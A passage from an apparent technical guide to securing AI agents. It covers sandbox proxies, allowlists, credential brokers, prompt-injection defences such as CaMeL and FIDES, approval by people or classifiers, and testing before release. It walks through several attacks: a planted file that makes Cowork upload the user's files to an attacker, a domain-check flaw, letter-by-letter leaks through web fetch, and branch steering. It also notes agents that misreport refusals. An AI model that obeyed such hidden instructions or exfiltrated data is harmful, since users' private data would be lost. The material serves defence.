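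Codex has separate settings for network access and for its proxy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning on the proxy doesn't grant network access. If a user turns on network access without the proxy, programs can connect to any outside address. Nothing then enforces the list of permitted domains, and someone who reads only that list could miss this.

Because most web traffic is encrypted, an ordinary proxy can identify a request's destination but can't read the rest of it. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex's read-only mode permits only the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods. It disables SOCKS5, a general protocol for passing connections through a proxy, because the proxy can't check whether a request inside an encrypted tunnel only reads data.

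A proxy can inspect encrypted requests if the sandbox's programs trust certificates the proxy issues. It then decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again. Some programs reject such certificates, and anyone who breaks into the proxy can read all the traffic. Even if the proxy inspects every request in full, allowing only GET requests doesn't prevent leaks, because a URL can carry data.

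### Name lookups and internal addresses

Before connecting to a site by name, a computer uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to find its numeric address. This lookup can leak data even if the firewall blocks every web connection. If a program looks up `susan-jones.example.com`, the query can travel to the server responsible for `example.com`, whose owner then has the name Susan Jones. The sandbox should therefore have no access to DNS, and the proxy should look up a name only after checking that it is on the allowlist.

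An attacker who controls a domain also controls its DNS answers. In DNS rebinding, the attacker's server first gives a harmless public address, which passes the proxy's check, and then an internal address when the connection starts. Codex refuses names that resolve to internal addresses or whose lookups fail or time out. OpenAI says this reduces the risk of rebinding without eliminating it. To eliminate it, the proxy has to connect to the address it checked instead of looking up the name again. OpenAI also recommends enforcing the limits at a lower network layer if attackers may control DNS answers.

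Sites change their addresses, so a firewall's list of permitted numeric addresses can become outdated. The firewall may then block a site that the agent needs, or permit an address that now belongs to someone else. Developers have to refresh the list as the DNS answers expire.

The proxy and firewall should also block three kinds of internal address:

- Loopback addresses lead back to the same machine.
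- Private addresses lead to other computers on the company's network.
- Link-local addresses work only on the local network segment. Cloud providers commonly use one for the metadata server, which gives a rented machine information about itself and often temporary passwords.

A program that reaches the metadata server may gain the host's access to other cloud services without escaping the sandbox. Codex's proxy blocks all three kinds of address by default, even when a name on the allowlist resolves to one of them. Google's *Introducing Code Execution* and, for Google's Cloud Run service, SecurityBrief UK report that some Google sandboxes cannot reach the metadata server. The research assistant's developers should also block access to it, and should give the host only the cloud permissions it needs to run sandboxes, so that a stolen credential is of little use if the block fails.

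### Separating set-up from work

Codex's cloud version runs in two phases because installing software usually requires internet access, while using it often doesn't. Set-up scripts have full internet access and can use any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. The Chinese edition of OpenAI's documentation, *智能体互联网访问*, described the same network defaults in September 2026.

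With this separation, a web page that the agent reads during its work can't make it download a malicious package. But installing a package can run code, so a malicious one could steal secrets during set-up or leave behind a program that later changes the agent's results. The developers should install fixed versions of packages that someone has reviewed, and add the customer table to the sandbox only after the network has closed. The drawback is that a task that needs a missing library has to wait until someone rebuilds the environment.

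### Defaults in current tools

Sandbox defaults can differ between products from the same company. Google Cloud's *Code Execution* describes a sandbox with no network access and a fixed set of libraries. *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, also from Google Cloud, describes a sandbox where the network is off until the developer supplies an allowlist.

The managed agents in Google's Gemini API have the opposite default. Schmid writes in *Gemini Managed Agents* that their sandboxes have unrestricted outbound access unless the developer restricts it. An example in Google's *Environments in managed agents* is consistent with this, since it installs packages in a new sandbox without any network settings. Google's *Gemini Environments API* lets developers set an allowlist and copy an existing environment, so they could probably prepare one with network access and run the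 agent in a more restricted copy.

| Tool | Default network access for programs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex, cloud | Open during set-up, off while the agent works |
| OpenAI Codex, on the user's computer | Off |
| Anthropic Claude Code, in its sandbox | Off |
| Anthropic Claude Cowork | Limited by an allowlist that includes Anthropic's API |
| Google Cloud Code Execution | None |
| Google Cloud managed agents | Off until the developer sets an allowlist |
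| Google Cloud Run sandboxes | Off until the developer enables it |
| Gemini API managed agents | Unrestricted |

These are documented defaults, so developers should still test the settings of their own deployment. Documentation for some tools is sparse. Google's *Code execution*, which covers a simpler tool in the Gemini API, specifies the libraries and a 30-second time limit but no network rule. Developers can combine this tool with Google Search, so they should find out whether the code it runs can make network connections.

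### How an allowlist can fail

An allowlist may permit a site for one purpose that an attacker can use for another. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine and has to contact Anthropic's own API. Anthropic learned of an attack that used this permitted connection:

1. An attacker gets a malicious file into the folder that the user shares with Cowork. The file contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
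2. Claude follows the instructions and reads other files in the folder.
3. It uploads them to Anthropic's file service with the attacker's key.
4. The proxy checks the destination, finds Anthropic's API on the allowlist and forwards the upload.
5. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

The virtual machine worked correctly, and the proxy followed its rule. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function it offers. The inventory of the agent's capabilities should therefore include what each permitted site can do.

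Anthropic fixed the problem with a second proxy that inspects requests to Anthropic's API and accepts only the token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the program's behalf. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one from any other customer's software. A program that gains control of the virtual machine might tamper with the proxy, so such a system still needs network limits outside the virtual machine.

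Ready-made allowlists can be too broad. Codex's "Common dependencies" list contains about 70 domains that programmers often need, including github.com, gitlab.com and google.com. Anyone can open a GitHub account and upload files to it. PromptArmor's *configuring codex securely across every platform and use case* reports that the list gives attackers several ways to send data out, and that attacks researchers have demonstrated still work. OpenAI also lets users restrict the permitted HTTP methods, which blocks ordinary uploads. A company can reduce the risk further by hosting its own copy of the packages it uses and allowing access only to that server, but it must then maintain the copy.

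Even a well-chosen list of trusted domains can fail if the software compares names incorrectly. According to *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, which the US government's National Vulnerability Database published on 3 February 2026, Claude Code used `startsWith()` to check whether its WebFetch tool could trust a domain. The name `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com` starts with the trusted name `modelcontextprotocol.io`, but it belongs to whoever owns `example.com`. An attacker could have registered a similar name and received requests, possibly containing private data, that Claude Code sent without asking the user.

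Anthropic fixed the fault in version 1.0.111. GitHub rated its severity 7.1 out of 10, which counts as high. The record describes what an attacker could have done but doesn't mention any actual theft.

Domain ownership follows the end of the name, so checking the beginning can't establish who owns a site. A careless check of the end can also go wrong. This table compares three ways to permit `modelcontextprotocol.io` and its subdomains:

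| Name requested | Starts with the permitted name | Ends with the permitted name | Is the permitted name, or ends with a dot followed by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `modelcontextprotocol.io` | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| `docs.modelcontextprotocol.io` | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com` | **Accepted wrongly** | Refused | Refused |
| `fakemodelcontextprotocol.io` | Refused | **Accepted wrongly** | Refused |

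Only the third method handles all four names correctly, but if a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain, it would permit all the customers' sites. For such a company, developers should list exact names. They should also check the destination again after every redirect, since a permitted page can redirect to another site.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A credential, such as a password, key or token, proves that a program has the right to use a service. A copy stolen from the sandbox may work from anywhere until someone cancels it. A credential broker avoids this by holding the credential outside the sandbox and adding it to approved requests.

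Suppose the company subscribes to a tariff database that requires a key, and the developers permit the research assistant's programs to contact it. The request would go through these steps:

1. The program requests a tariff number and includes a placeholder instead of the key.
2. The proxy checks that the request goes to the database and only reads tariffs.
3. The broker replaces the placeholder with a token that can only read tariffs and expires after a few minutes.
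4. The proxy forwards the request and returns the answer without the token.

*Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes a working version for the Gemini API. GitHub's command-line program won't run without a token, so the agent gives it the word "dummy". When the program contacts GitHub, Google's proxy replaces the dummy token with the real one, which never enters the sandbox.

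Other products limit what a credential can do. When a developer connects cloud storage to one of Google Cloud's managed agents, the sandbox receives a token restricted to the specified directories. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the password store on their computer, and the virtual machine receives a restricted token for the session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's other access.

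A broker hides the credential from a program but doesn't prevent the program from using the access that the credential gives. In Schmid's example, a hostile program can't copy the GitHub token, but it can send requests through the proxy. If the token allows writing to a public project, the program can publish private data there. The token should have only the permissions that the task needs, and the proxy should refuse any other action.

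The proxy should also reject credentials that it didn't issue. Otherwise, an attacker can supply a key to their own account, as happened with Cowork, and protecting the user's key makes no difference.

Developers have to write separate rules for each service, which takes time. Some services also require each request to be signed with a secret key, so the broker has to create the signature itself instead of just replacing a placeholder.

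### Web fetch as a way to send data

Blocking the sandbox's network access doesn't restrict the web fetch tool, which runs outside the sandbox and needs its own limits. Anthropic's version, for example, sends requests from Anthropic's servers, so they never pass through the developer's proxy.

Anthropic lets the model open only addresses that have already appeared in a user's message, in the result of a tool that the developer runs, or in an earlier search or fetch result. A page can't make the model add a customer's name to the end of an attacker's address and open it, because the combined address has never appeared before. Software outside the model enforces this rule, so an attacker can't get around it by persuading the model.

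The rule excludes addresses that come from programs in Anthropic's own code execution container, so a program there can't pass the customer table to web fetch as a list of links. But the research assistant's Python tool runs in the developers' gVisor sandbox, so its output counts as the result of a developer's tool. Web fetch could therefore be allowed to open any address that a Python program prints. The developers should remove web addresses from the program's output before returning it to the model, although the assistant then can't open a useful link that a program finds in a file.

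User messages can cause a similar problem. Willison pointed out in 2025 that many applications insert untrusted text into the user's message. If the research assistant's harness puts an uploaded document there, the rule treats every link in the document as if the analyst had supplied it.

The rule also allowed Ayush Paul's letter-by-letter attack, reported in July 2026, because every link had appeared on a page the tool had already fetched. Willison (2026) adds in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder for a human to notice.

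Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, the company's fix, which stops the tool from following such links, prevents the attack "for now". The attack and fix concerned the Claude app. In June 2026, before the fix, Anthropic's API documentation listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source of addresses, so API developers should test whether their version follows such links.

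Because some risk remains, Anthropic suggests that developers concerned about data theft turn web fetch off, cap the number of requests with `max_uses` or permit only known safe domains with `allowed_domains`. There was no default limit in June 2026, so developers need to set the cap themselves. With dynamic filtering, the cap may also miss some fetches the model makes from code.

By default, Codex's web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of requesting the live pages. An attacker who owns a page therefore receives no request when the agent reads the stored copy, though OpenAI still receives the search query. The copy may be out of date, a problem for an analyst who needs import rules that changed this morning. It may also contain hidden instructions, and OpenAI tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

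### How much a few requests can leak

Suppose an agent can make five requests in a session and may compose each address freely, up to 250 characters. Anthropic's tool has this length limit. The addresses can carry at most:

5 × 250 = 1,250 characters

The real amount is a little smaller because each address must also include the name of the attacker's site, but it is still enough to hold the names and phone numbers of several customers.

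Now suppose the agent can only choose among 64 known links, all of which lead to sites that the attacker can monitor. The attacker learns which link the agent chose each time. A choice among N equally available options carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Since 64 is 2⁶, each choice carries at most 6 bits, and five choices carry at most:

5 × log₂ 64 = 5 × 6 = 30 bits

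If each character in a free-form address can take 64 values, it also carries 6 bits. The 1,250 characters would then carry 7,500 bits, 250 times as much as the five choices.

A limit of 30 bits a session protects a large table but not a short secret. Thirty bits can identify one possibility out of about 1.07 billion, which is enough to send any six-letter name or six-digit security code. A customer table with 10,000 rows of 100 characters contains a million characters. An attacker would need 800 sessions to copy it at 1,250 characters a session, or 200,000 sessions at 30 bits a session, again counting 6 bits per character. Compressing the table first would reduce both numbers.

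The 30-bit limit assumes five choices among 64 links. If the attacker's page offers 4,096 links, each choice carries 12 bits and five choices carry 60. The times between requests can also carry information. If the agent can stop before the fifth request, that is another possible signal, but it raises the 30-bit limit only to about 30.02 bits.

The number of requests has a larger effect. A site with one link for each letter of the alphabet can receive one letter per request. With a cap of five requests per session, Paul's method could have revealed only five letters, instead of a name, a city and an employer.

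| Limit on web fetch | Most that five requests can send to an attacker | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of up to 250 characters | 1,250 characters | Very long addresses, and any page after the fifth |
| Only 64 known links | 30 bits, plus anything sent through timing | Pages whose addresses it would have to work out |
| Only a few trusted domains | Nothing directly, if those sites can't pass data on | Useful pages on all other sites |
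| Only stored copies of pages | Nothing to the page's owner | Recent changes, and pages missing from the index |
| No web fetch | Nothing through this tool | Everything except what search results contain |

### Network settings for the research assistant

The developers can block network access and DNS lookups for the assistant's Python programs. They should limit web fetch to official customs and tariff sites, and to perhaps ten requests per task. Before adding a site, they should check whether it publishes visitors' comments, accepts uploads or redirects to addresses that a visitor supplies.

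These settings support listing web fetch in the inventory as unable to send data to an attacker, which lowers the number of combinations with the lethal trifecta from 10 to 6. All six include e-mail, so the limits on outside addresses and on images in messages are still necessary.

The analyst will sometimes need a trade blog that isn't on the allowlist. The company could provide a second session with open web access but without the customer table or e-mail. The analyst could do the research there, check the facts and enter them in the restricted session. This takes more work than a single session, but a malicious page can't make the agent in the open session send out the customer table, because that session doesn't contain it.

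## Keeping web content from deciding what the code does

Network rules can keep the customer table inside the company, but they don't stop a web page from influencing what the research assistant's programs calculate. A script copied from a trade blog still runs in a sandbox with no network access. Developers have to prevent this inside the agent, by controlling what is in a model's context when it writes code or calls a tool.

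### Taking tools away after reading

The simplest method is to automate the kind of mid-session switch that Meta described for its Rule of Two. The agent loses its dangerous tools once it has read something a stranger could have written. The harness labels the context window "trusted" until the first web page arrives and "untrusted" for the rest of the session, and it checks the label before each tool call.

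*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds this check into a programming library. Once an agent has read a page from phony.com, the label lists that site as an influence. If the agent then tries to write to a destination that accepts only the user's influence, the program stops with an error.

The drawback is that many useful tasks require reading before acting. The analyst's usual request starts with the new import rules and ends with a Python program and an e-mail, so the assistant would lose both tools halfway through. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured the loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. An agent using GPT-4o completed about 84% of the tasks on average across the settings, but about 42% when the harness enforced rules of this kind.

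### Planning before reading

An agent can keep its tools if it decides how to use them before any tool returns outside data. In this plan-then-execute pattern, which *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends, the model writes its entire plan first, and the software then holds the plan fixed. An instruction on a web page to email the customer table to a stranger therefore can't add that step to the plan.

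The plan fixes which tools run and in what order, but not the data that passes between them. If one step summarises a page and the next emails the summary, the page's author can still influence what the recipient reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) predicts that an assistant will remain as useful for most tasks under this pattern if it can write a sufficiently rich and flexible plan. Later tests suggest that this condition is hard to meet.

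### A reader without tools

Some model still has to read the pages. In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model receives the user's request and calls the tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The harness stores the quarantined model's output in a variable. The privileged model can have the harness pass a variable such as `rates` to a program without having the variable's contents in its context.

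Developers can narrow the channel further by requiring typed values, such as a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. Constrained decoding enforces the type by letting the model produce only tokens that fit the required format. For example, a tariff number field that accepts only eight digits cannot contain a shell command.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) compared this separation with weaker defences, using injections that reworded a request to leak a secret. The model leaked the secret in 21.2% of attacks with no defence, in 38.8% when markers separated the page from the instructions, and in 32.5% with SecAlign, which trains a model to distinguish instructions from data. The differences among these three rates may not mean much, but both defences clearly failed. With a planner and a separate reader, the rate was 0% because the reader never had access to the secret.

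### CaMeL

A value of the right type can still be harmful. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a message, and the agent has to find Bob's address in a chat channel. An attacker who posts in the channel can get the model reading it to return the attacker's address, which is also of the right type. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which addresses this by recording where each value came from.

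Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the system works. For Bob's message, it would go through these steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, gets Bob's address from the quarantined model and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It reads the channel and tags the messages with their source.
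3. The quarantined model extracts an address. The interpreter stores it with tags that record its sources and who may read it.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter gives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags to a policy, a small Python function that allows or refuses the call. A policy that requires a trusted recipient refuses an address that came from the channel.

CaMeL's design papers call these tags "capabilities", a term from computer security that has nothing to do with an agent's tools.

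In CaMeL, text from a page can't add or reorder the program's steps, because the model that writes the program never reads the page. The policies protect the values that pass through those steps, but only against flows that someone has thought to forbid. In the example, the policy also blocks Bob's real address if it came from the same channel, so the user has to supply it or approve the call.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes this reasoning in a small programming language that can express CaMeL's design. The paper proves that, in this language, changing untrusted data can't change any value that the program's tests identify as trusted, a property called non-interference. The proof assumes that the labels are correct, so it doesn't protect against a stranger's data that a developer has marked as trusted.

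Two teams tested CaMeL again in 2026. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of the released code, which may have lowered the completion rate. *Kairos* (2026) also found very strong protection and low completion, with attack success rates of 0.2% and 0.4% for two different models and completion rates of 38.0% and 40.4% without attacks.

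CaMeL also adds calls to the quarantined model and requires someone to write the policies. It checks each policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so a long task can fail at its last step, after the developer has paid for all the earlier model calls.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced in the same 2025 paper, also tracks where data came from, but its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. This lets the planner respond to some of what it finds.

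Every piece of data carries an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who could read every part may read it. Microsoft gives the example of an agent answering Alex's e-mail. One message, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco. After the agent has read both, the permitted readers of its reply are:

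{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without approval. This also prevents an honest mistake, since Marco need not have attacked anyone.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES replaces the untrusted parts with variable names and leaves the trusted parts visible. The planner can pass a variable to another tool unread, have a quarantined model extract information from it, or read it directly. Reading it makes the planner's context untrusted, so the planner can no longer call tools that require a trusted context.

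Before each call, a policy engine requires that consequential actions come from a trusted context, that data go only to people entitled to read it, or both. Developers can relax the first requirement according to how much information the untrusted data can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so a policy might let the planner read whether an e-mail contains a meeting request and act on the answer. An unrestricted string could contain new instructions, so the policy would still refuse it.

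The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, is that secret data can't pass directly into anything an attacker can observe. It doesn't cover timing leaks or implicit flows, in which the agent's behavior depends on a secret. For example, if the agent sends a request only when a customer's debt exceeds a certain amount, someone watching the requests learns something about the debt. Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because blocking every implicit flow would rule out too many ordinary tool calls.

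They tested FIDES with GPT-4o. These are the percentages of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| **Mean of the four** | **84.3** | **41.9** | **50.0** |

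The paper's headline result, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, refers to the difference between the last two columns. FIDES's completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's. It does better with a better model. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the basic agent with policies grew to 16 points. Many of GPT-4o's failures came from mixing up variable names or making unnecessary calls.

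Attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policies. Without the policies, FIDES still allowed 21 successes, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following the instructions inside. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, so the test shows that the enforcement works, but not that a company would label its own data correctly. They also did not count as successes cases in which an attacker changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's steps.

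They did not measure in detail how much time and how many tokens the system uses. Each query to the quarantined model adds to both, and their version made only one tool call at a time.

### Successors in 2026

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like the table's are unfair to FIDES, because they let the unprotected agent act freely when in practice its users would have to approve many of its actions. They argue that it would be fairer to compare how many tasks each agent can complete safely without interrupting anyone.

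Prudentia is an agent that adds two abilities to FIDES. It has access to the labels and policies, so it can plan around them, and it can ask a person to endorse data instead of approving individual actions. For example, if an e-mail lists ten jobs, the user can read and endorse the e-mail once instead of approving each job. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. Because endorsement makes the whole e-mail trusted, the benefit depends on the user noticing any hostile sentence in it.

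Nikolaou and colleagues add a check to CaMeL before the program starts. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a diagram of its possible states and searches every path for rule violations. A rule might forbid sending messages to any untrusted address, for example. If the search finds a violation, the privileged model receives a description of the path and tries to repair the program. No tool has run by then, so there is nothing to undo. The search handles loops conservatively, so it may reject some safe programs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, so that a hostile database entry remains untrusted when one agent passes it to another.

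Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers on 20 May, as part of the company's Agent Framework. By default, it hides untrusted results from the main model. But if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats that tool as trusted and public, so an unlabelled web fetch tool would defeat the protection without any warning. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a programming agent, also has an experimental version, which doesn't yet cover every tool.

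Agents still complete fewer tasks under both approaches. In *Kairos*, a less restrictive defence called Progent completed 78.2% and 82.1% of tasks with the two models, about twice as many as CaMeL, but 11.5% and 5.4% of attacks succeeded. In *SecureClaw*, the paper's own system and Progent each completed 59 of the 97 tasks. The difference between Progent's results in the two papers shows how much they depend on the model and the set-up. The benchmark may also make some defences look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses tasks that change as the agent works, found that completion fell sharply for the GPT-4o defences it tested.

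### False values and changing plans

These designs keep instructions in a page from controlling the agent, but the page can still supply false data. If a reader returns a tariff of 2.5% when the real figure is 25%, the result is still a valid number. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply false data instead of instructions. CaMeL with its normal policies allowed 23.1% of them to succeed. A strict version that also tracks implicit flows stopped them all, because it treats an action as untrusted if the decision to take it depended on untrusted data. This rule would also block many legitimate decisions.

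The other problem is that some tasks can't have a fixed plan. If the analyst asks the assistant to complete whatever forms a new regulation requires, nobody can write the steps before reading the regulation. Costa and colleagues found that the data affected which steps were right in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

A plan can include branches for several possibilities. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used many such branches in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, where the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model writes a complete plan without seeing the screen, and the plan includes yes-or-no questions for the reader to answer, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for a typical AgentDojo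 plan. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that could see the screen throughout.

The branches create a new weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The reader reports a banner, the agent follows the plan's instructions to close it, and the click opens the attacker's site, even though every step was in the plan. Checking the page's code or consulting a second reader makes this harder, but the team designed attacks against both checks.

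### Approval by people

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, or the developer has no policy, the usual fallback is to ask a person. But the person often sees only the proposed action, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge it may lie elsewhere. A request to run a Python program looks the same to the analyst whether its tariff numbers came from the customs office or from a blog.

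People also approve by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone is weak evidence of habit. The planted-command test, in which only 13.6% of developers refused, is stronger evidence. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The developers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with real projects.

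By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to approve certain shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python program, which in practice lets the agent run any code, including code from a web page.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This suggests that people read plans, though some probably disliked the approach without seeing any danger in it. Developers should therefore ask fewer questions, each covering a larger decision, and show where the important values came from.

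### Approval by a second model

In Anthropic's auto mode, the second model is a classifier that allows or blocks each action. The mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. According to Pik (2026), of the security firm Backslash, the version released in spring 2026 received the user's request and the proposed action but not the agent's reasoning. A manipulated agent therefore couldn't get an action approved by supplying a plausible justification. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

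The classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it with artificial attacks inserted into records of real programming work, and the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic published these figures about its own product, though Apollo kept some of the attacks secret from the company. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intention is unclear or it has too little information about the environment.

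In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models without any approval step. Results for OpenAI's Codex are clearer evidence that a second model can help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when an automated reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI has updated the reviewer since then.

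The classifier appears to judge routine actions better than a tired person does. It still makes mistakes that an attacker can search for, so it should only supplement a rule about where a program came from. It also probably wouldn't catch a false tariff number, because a program that contains one looks harmless.

### The research assistant as a reader and a coder

The developers can divide the research assistant into two models with ordinary software between them:

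| Part | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | The analyst's request, the table's column names, row counts and error types | Writes the plan, the Python program and a template for the e-mail |
| Harness | Everything, but only as data | Fetches pages, runs the program, fills in the template and enforces the rules |
| Reader | One page at a time and a question about it | Fills in a form |

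The coder finishes the program before the harness fetches the first page. The reader's form has fields only for an eight-digit product code, a percentage and a starting date. The harness checks each field, adds the page's address and saves the result as a data file, which the program opens. The harness must never paste the values into the program's source, where a badly formed value might run as code.

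In these calls, only the coder may supply program text, and only the analyst may supply the recipient's address. The coder may never see page text or table cells, so it receives error types instead of full error messages, which can quote the cell that caused the error. The developers also have to switch off dynamic filtering in the fetch tool, because otherwise the model that reads the pages would write programs too.

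If a trade blog contains a script with hidden instructions, the form has no field where the reader could put either one, but a false percentage would still fit. The harness can reduce this risk by requiring the same figure from two official pages and stopping if they differ. The e-mail can also give the source of each figure so that the colleague can check it.

This version can still handle the analyst's usual request, because its steps are known in advance. It can no longer do the following:

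- use a script that it finds on a website
- follow a project's installation instructions, or install a library that a page recommends
- read a new regulation and take whatever steps it requires
- follow an unexpected lead from one page to another
- look at the strange rows in a downloaded file and rewrite the program to suit them

The analyst can do some of this work in the separate session that has open web access but no customer table or e-mail. If a script found there looks useful, a programmer can review it and add it to the restricted assistant's library. The assistant can then run the script with the customer table, and a named person is responsible for the code.

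## Testing the combination before release

Splitting the research assistant into a reader and a coder is meant to keep web pages from supplying program text, but the developers still have to check that it does. If they test only the finished assistant and every attack fails, they won't know whether the controls stopped the attacks, the model ignored them, or the attacks were too weak to work on any agent.

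### Four versions of the same agent

The developers can separate these explanations by running the same tasks on four versions of the assistant:

| Version | Web search and fetch | Python | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | Yes | No | Off |
| Code only | No | Yes | Off |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Off |
| Both with controls | Yes | Yes | On |

The controls are the list of permitted sites, the limits on e-mail, and the split between reader and coder. Everything else stays the same, including the model version, the customer table and the e-mail tool. Each trial starts in a fresh session.

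Default settings can spoil the comparison. Dynamic filtering would let the retrieval-only version run code, and an open sandbox network would let the code-only version download pages. The developers should turn off dynamic filtering and sandbox network access in all four versions.

Every task follows the analyst's usual request, and one of the pages the assistant needs contains a planted attack. The code-only version can't fetch that page, so the testers give it the import rules in a file written by staff. If they pasted the hostile page into the file instead, they would be fetching it on the assistant's behalf, and this version would in effect have both capabilities.

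Some of the attacks have to be on copies of the permitted customs sites, because if every hostile page is on a blocked site, the fourth version tests only the allowlist.

### Scoring changes in the environment

The tests need a closed network with invented customers, copies of the websites, a mail server that delivers nothing to the outside, and a server that simulates the attacker. The network must be closed because agents under test have attacked real organisations when the isolation failed.

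After each trial, a script checks for customer records on the attacker's server or in a stranger's inbox, for programs that contain a marker from the hostile page, and for products in the summary that shouldn't be there. A program can compress or encode the table before sending it, so the script should flag every request to the attacker's server, and a person should inspect any request the script can't decode.

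An agent's account of its own actions is poor evidence. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* that an agent may claim to have refused after making a harmful call, or claim to have complied without changing anything. Their test system first checks the state of the environment, such as sent messages and altered files, and uses the log of tool calls if the state is inconclusive. It considers the agent's reply only when the reply itself would be the harm, for example because it contains a password.

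### Reading the counts

Suppose the developers run 300 different tasks on each version and get these invented results:

| Outcome in 300 tasks | Retrieval only | Code only | Both | Both with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's program runs | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Customer data reaches the attacker | 6 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| The summary names the wrong products | 9 | 3 | 30 | 12 |
| The assistant completes the task correctly | 165 | 255 | 261 | 222 |

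The zeros for a stranger's program in the first two columns follow from the design, because neither version has both the stranger's text and a way to run it. The same was true of most of the low single-skill rates in SCR-Bench. The useful figure is 48, which measures how often the model runs a stranger's program when it can.

Customer data can leak without Python, since hidden text can get the assistant to e-mail the table. If combining the tools added nothing, the version with both would leak about as often as the two single versions together:

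6 + 0 = 6 trials

It leaked in 27, so the combination accounts for about 21 leaks, or 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 3 to 11 points, which excludes zero, so the developers have good evidence that the pair creates a risk of its own.

The two single-tool versions together made 12 wrong-product errors and the combined version made 30, so the combination added about 18. The controls reduced the combined version's errors to 12. Someone has to read those 12 logs to find out which errors came from a false percentage that fitted the reader's form and which came from ordinary programming mistakes, like the three in the code-only version.

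The last row shows that the assistant completed 39 fewer tasks with the controls on. An assistant that refused every request would cause no harmful outcomes, so the developers should always report completed tasks alongside harmful outcomes. They should also run a set of tasks with no planted attacks to see how the assistant performs in ordinary use.

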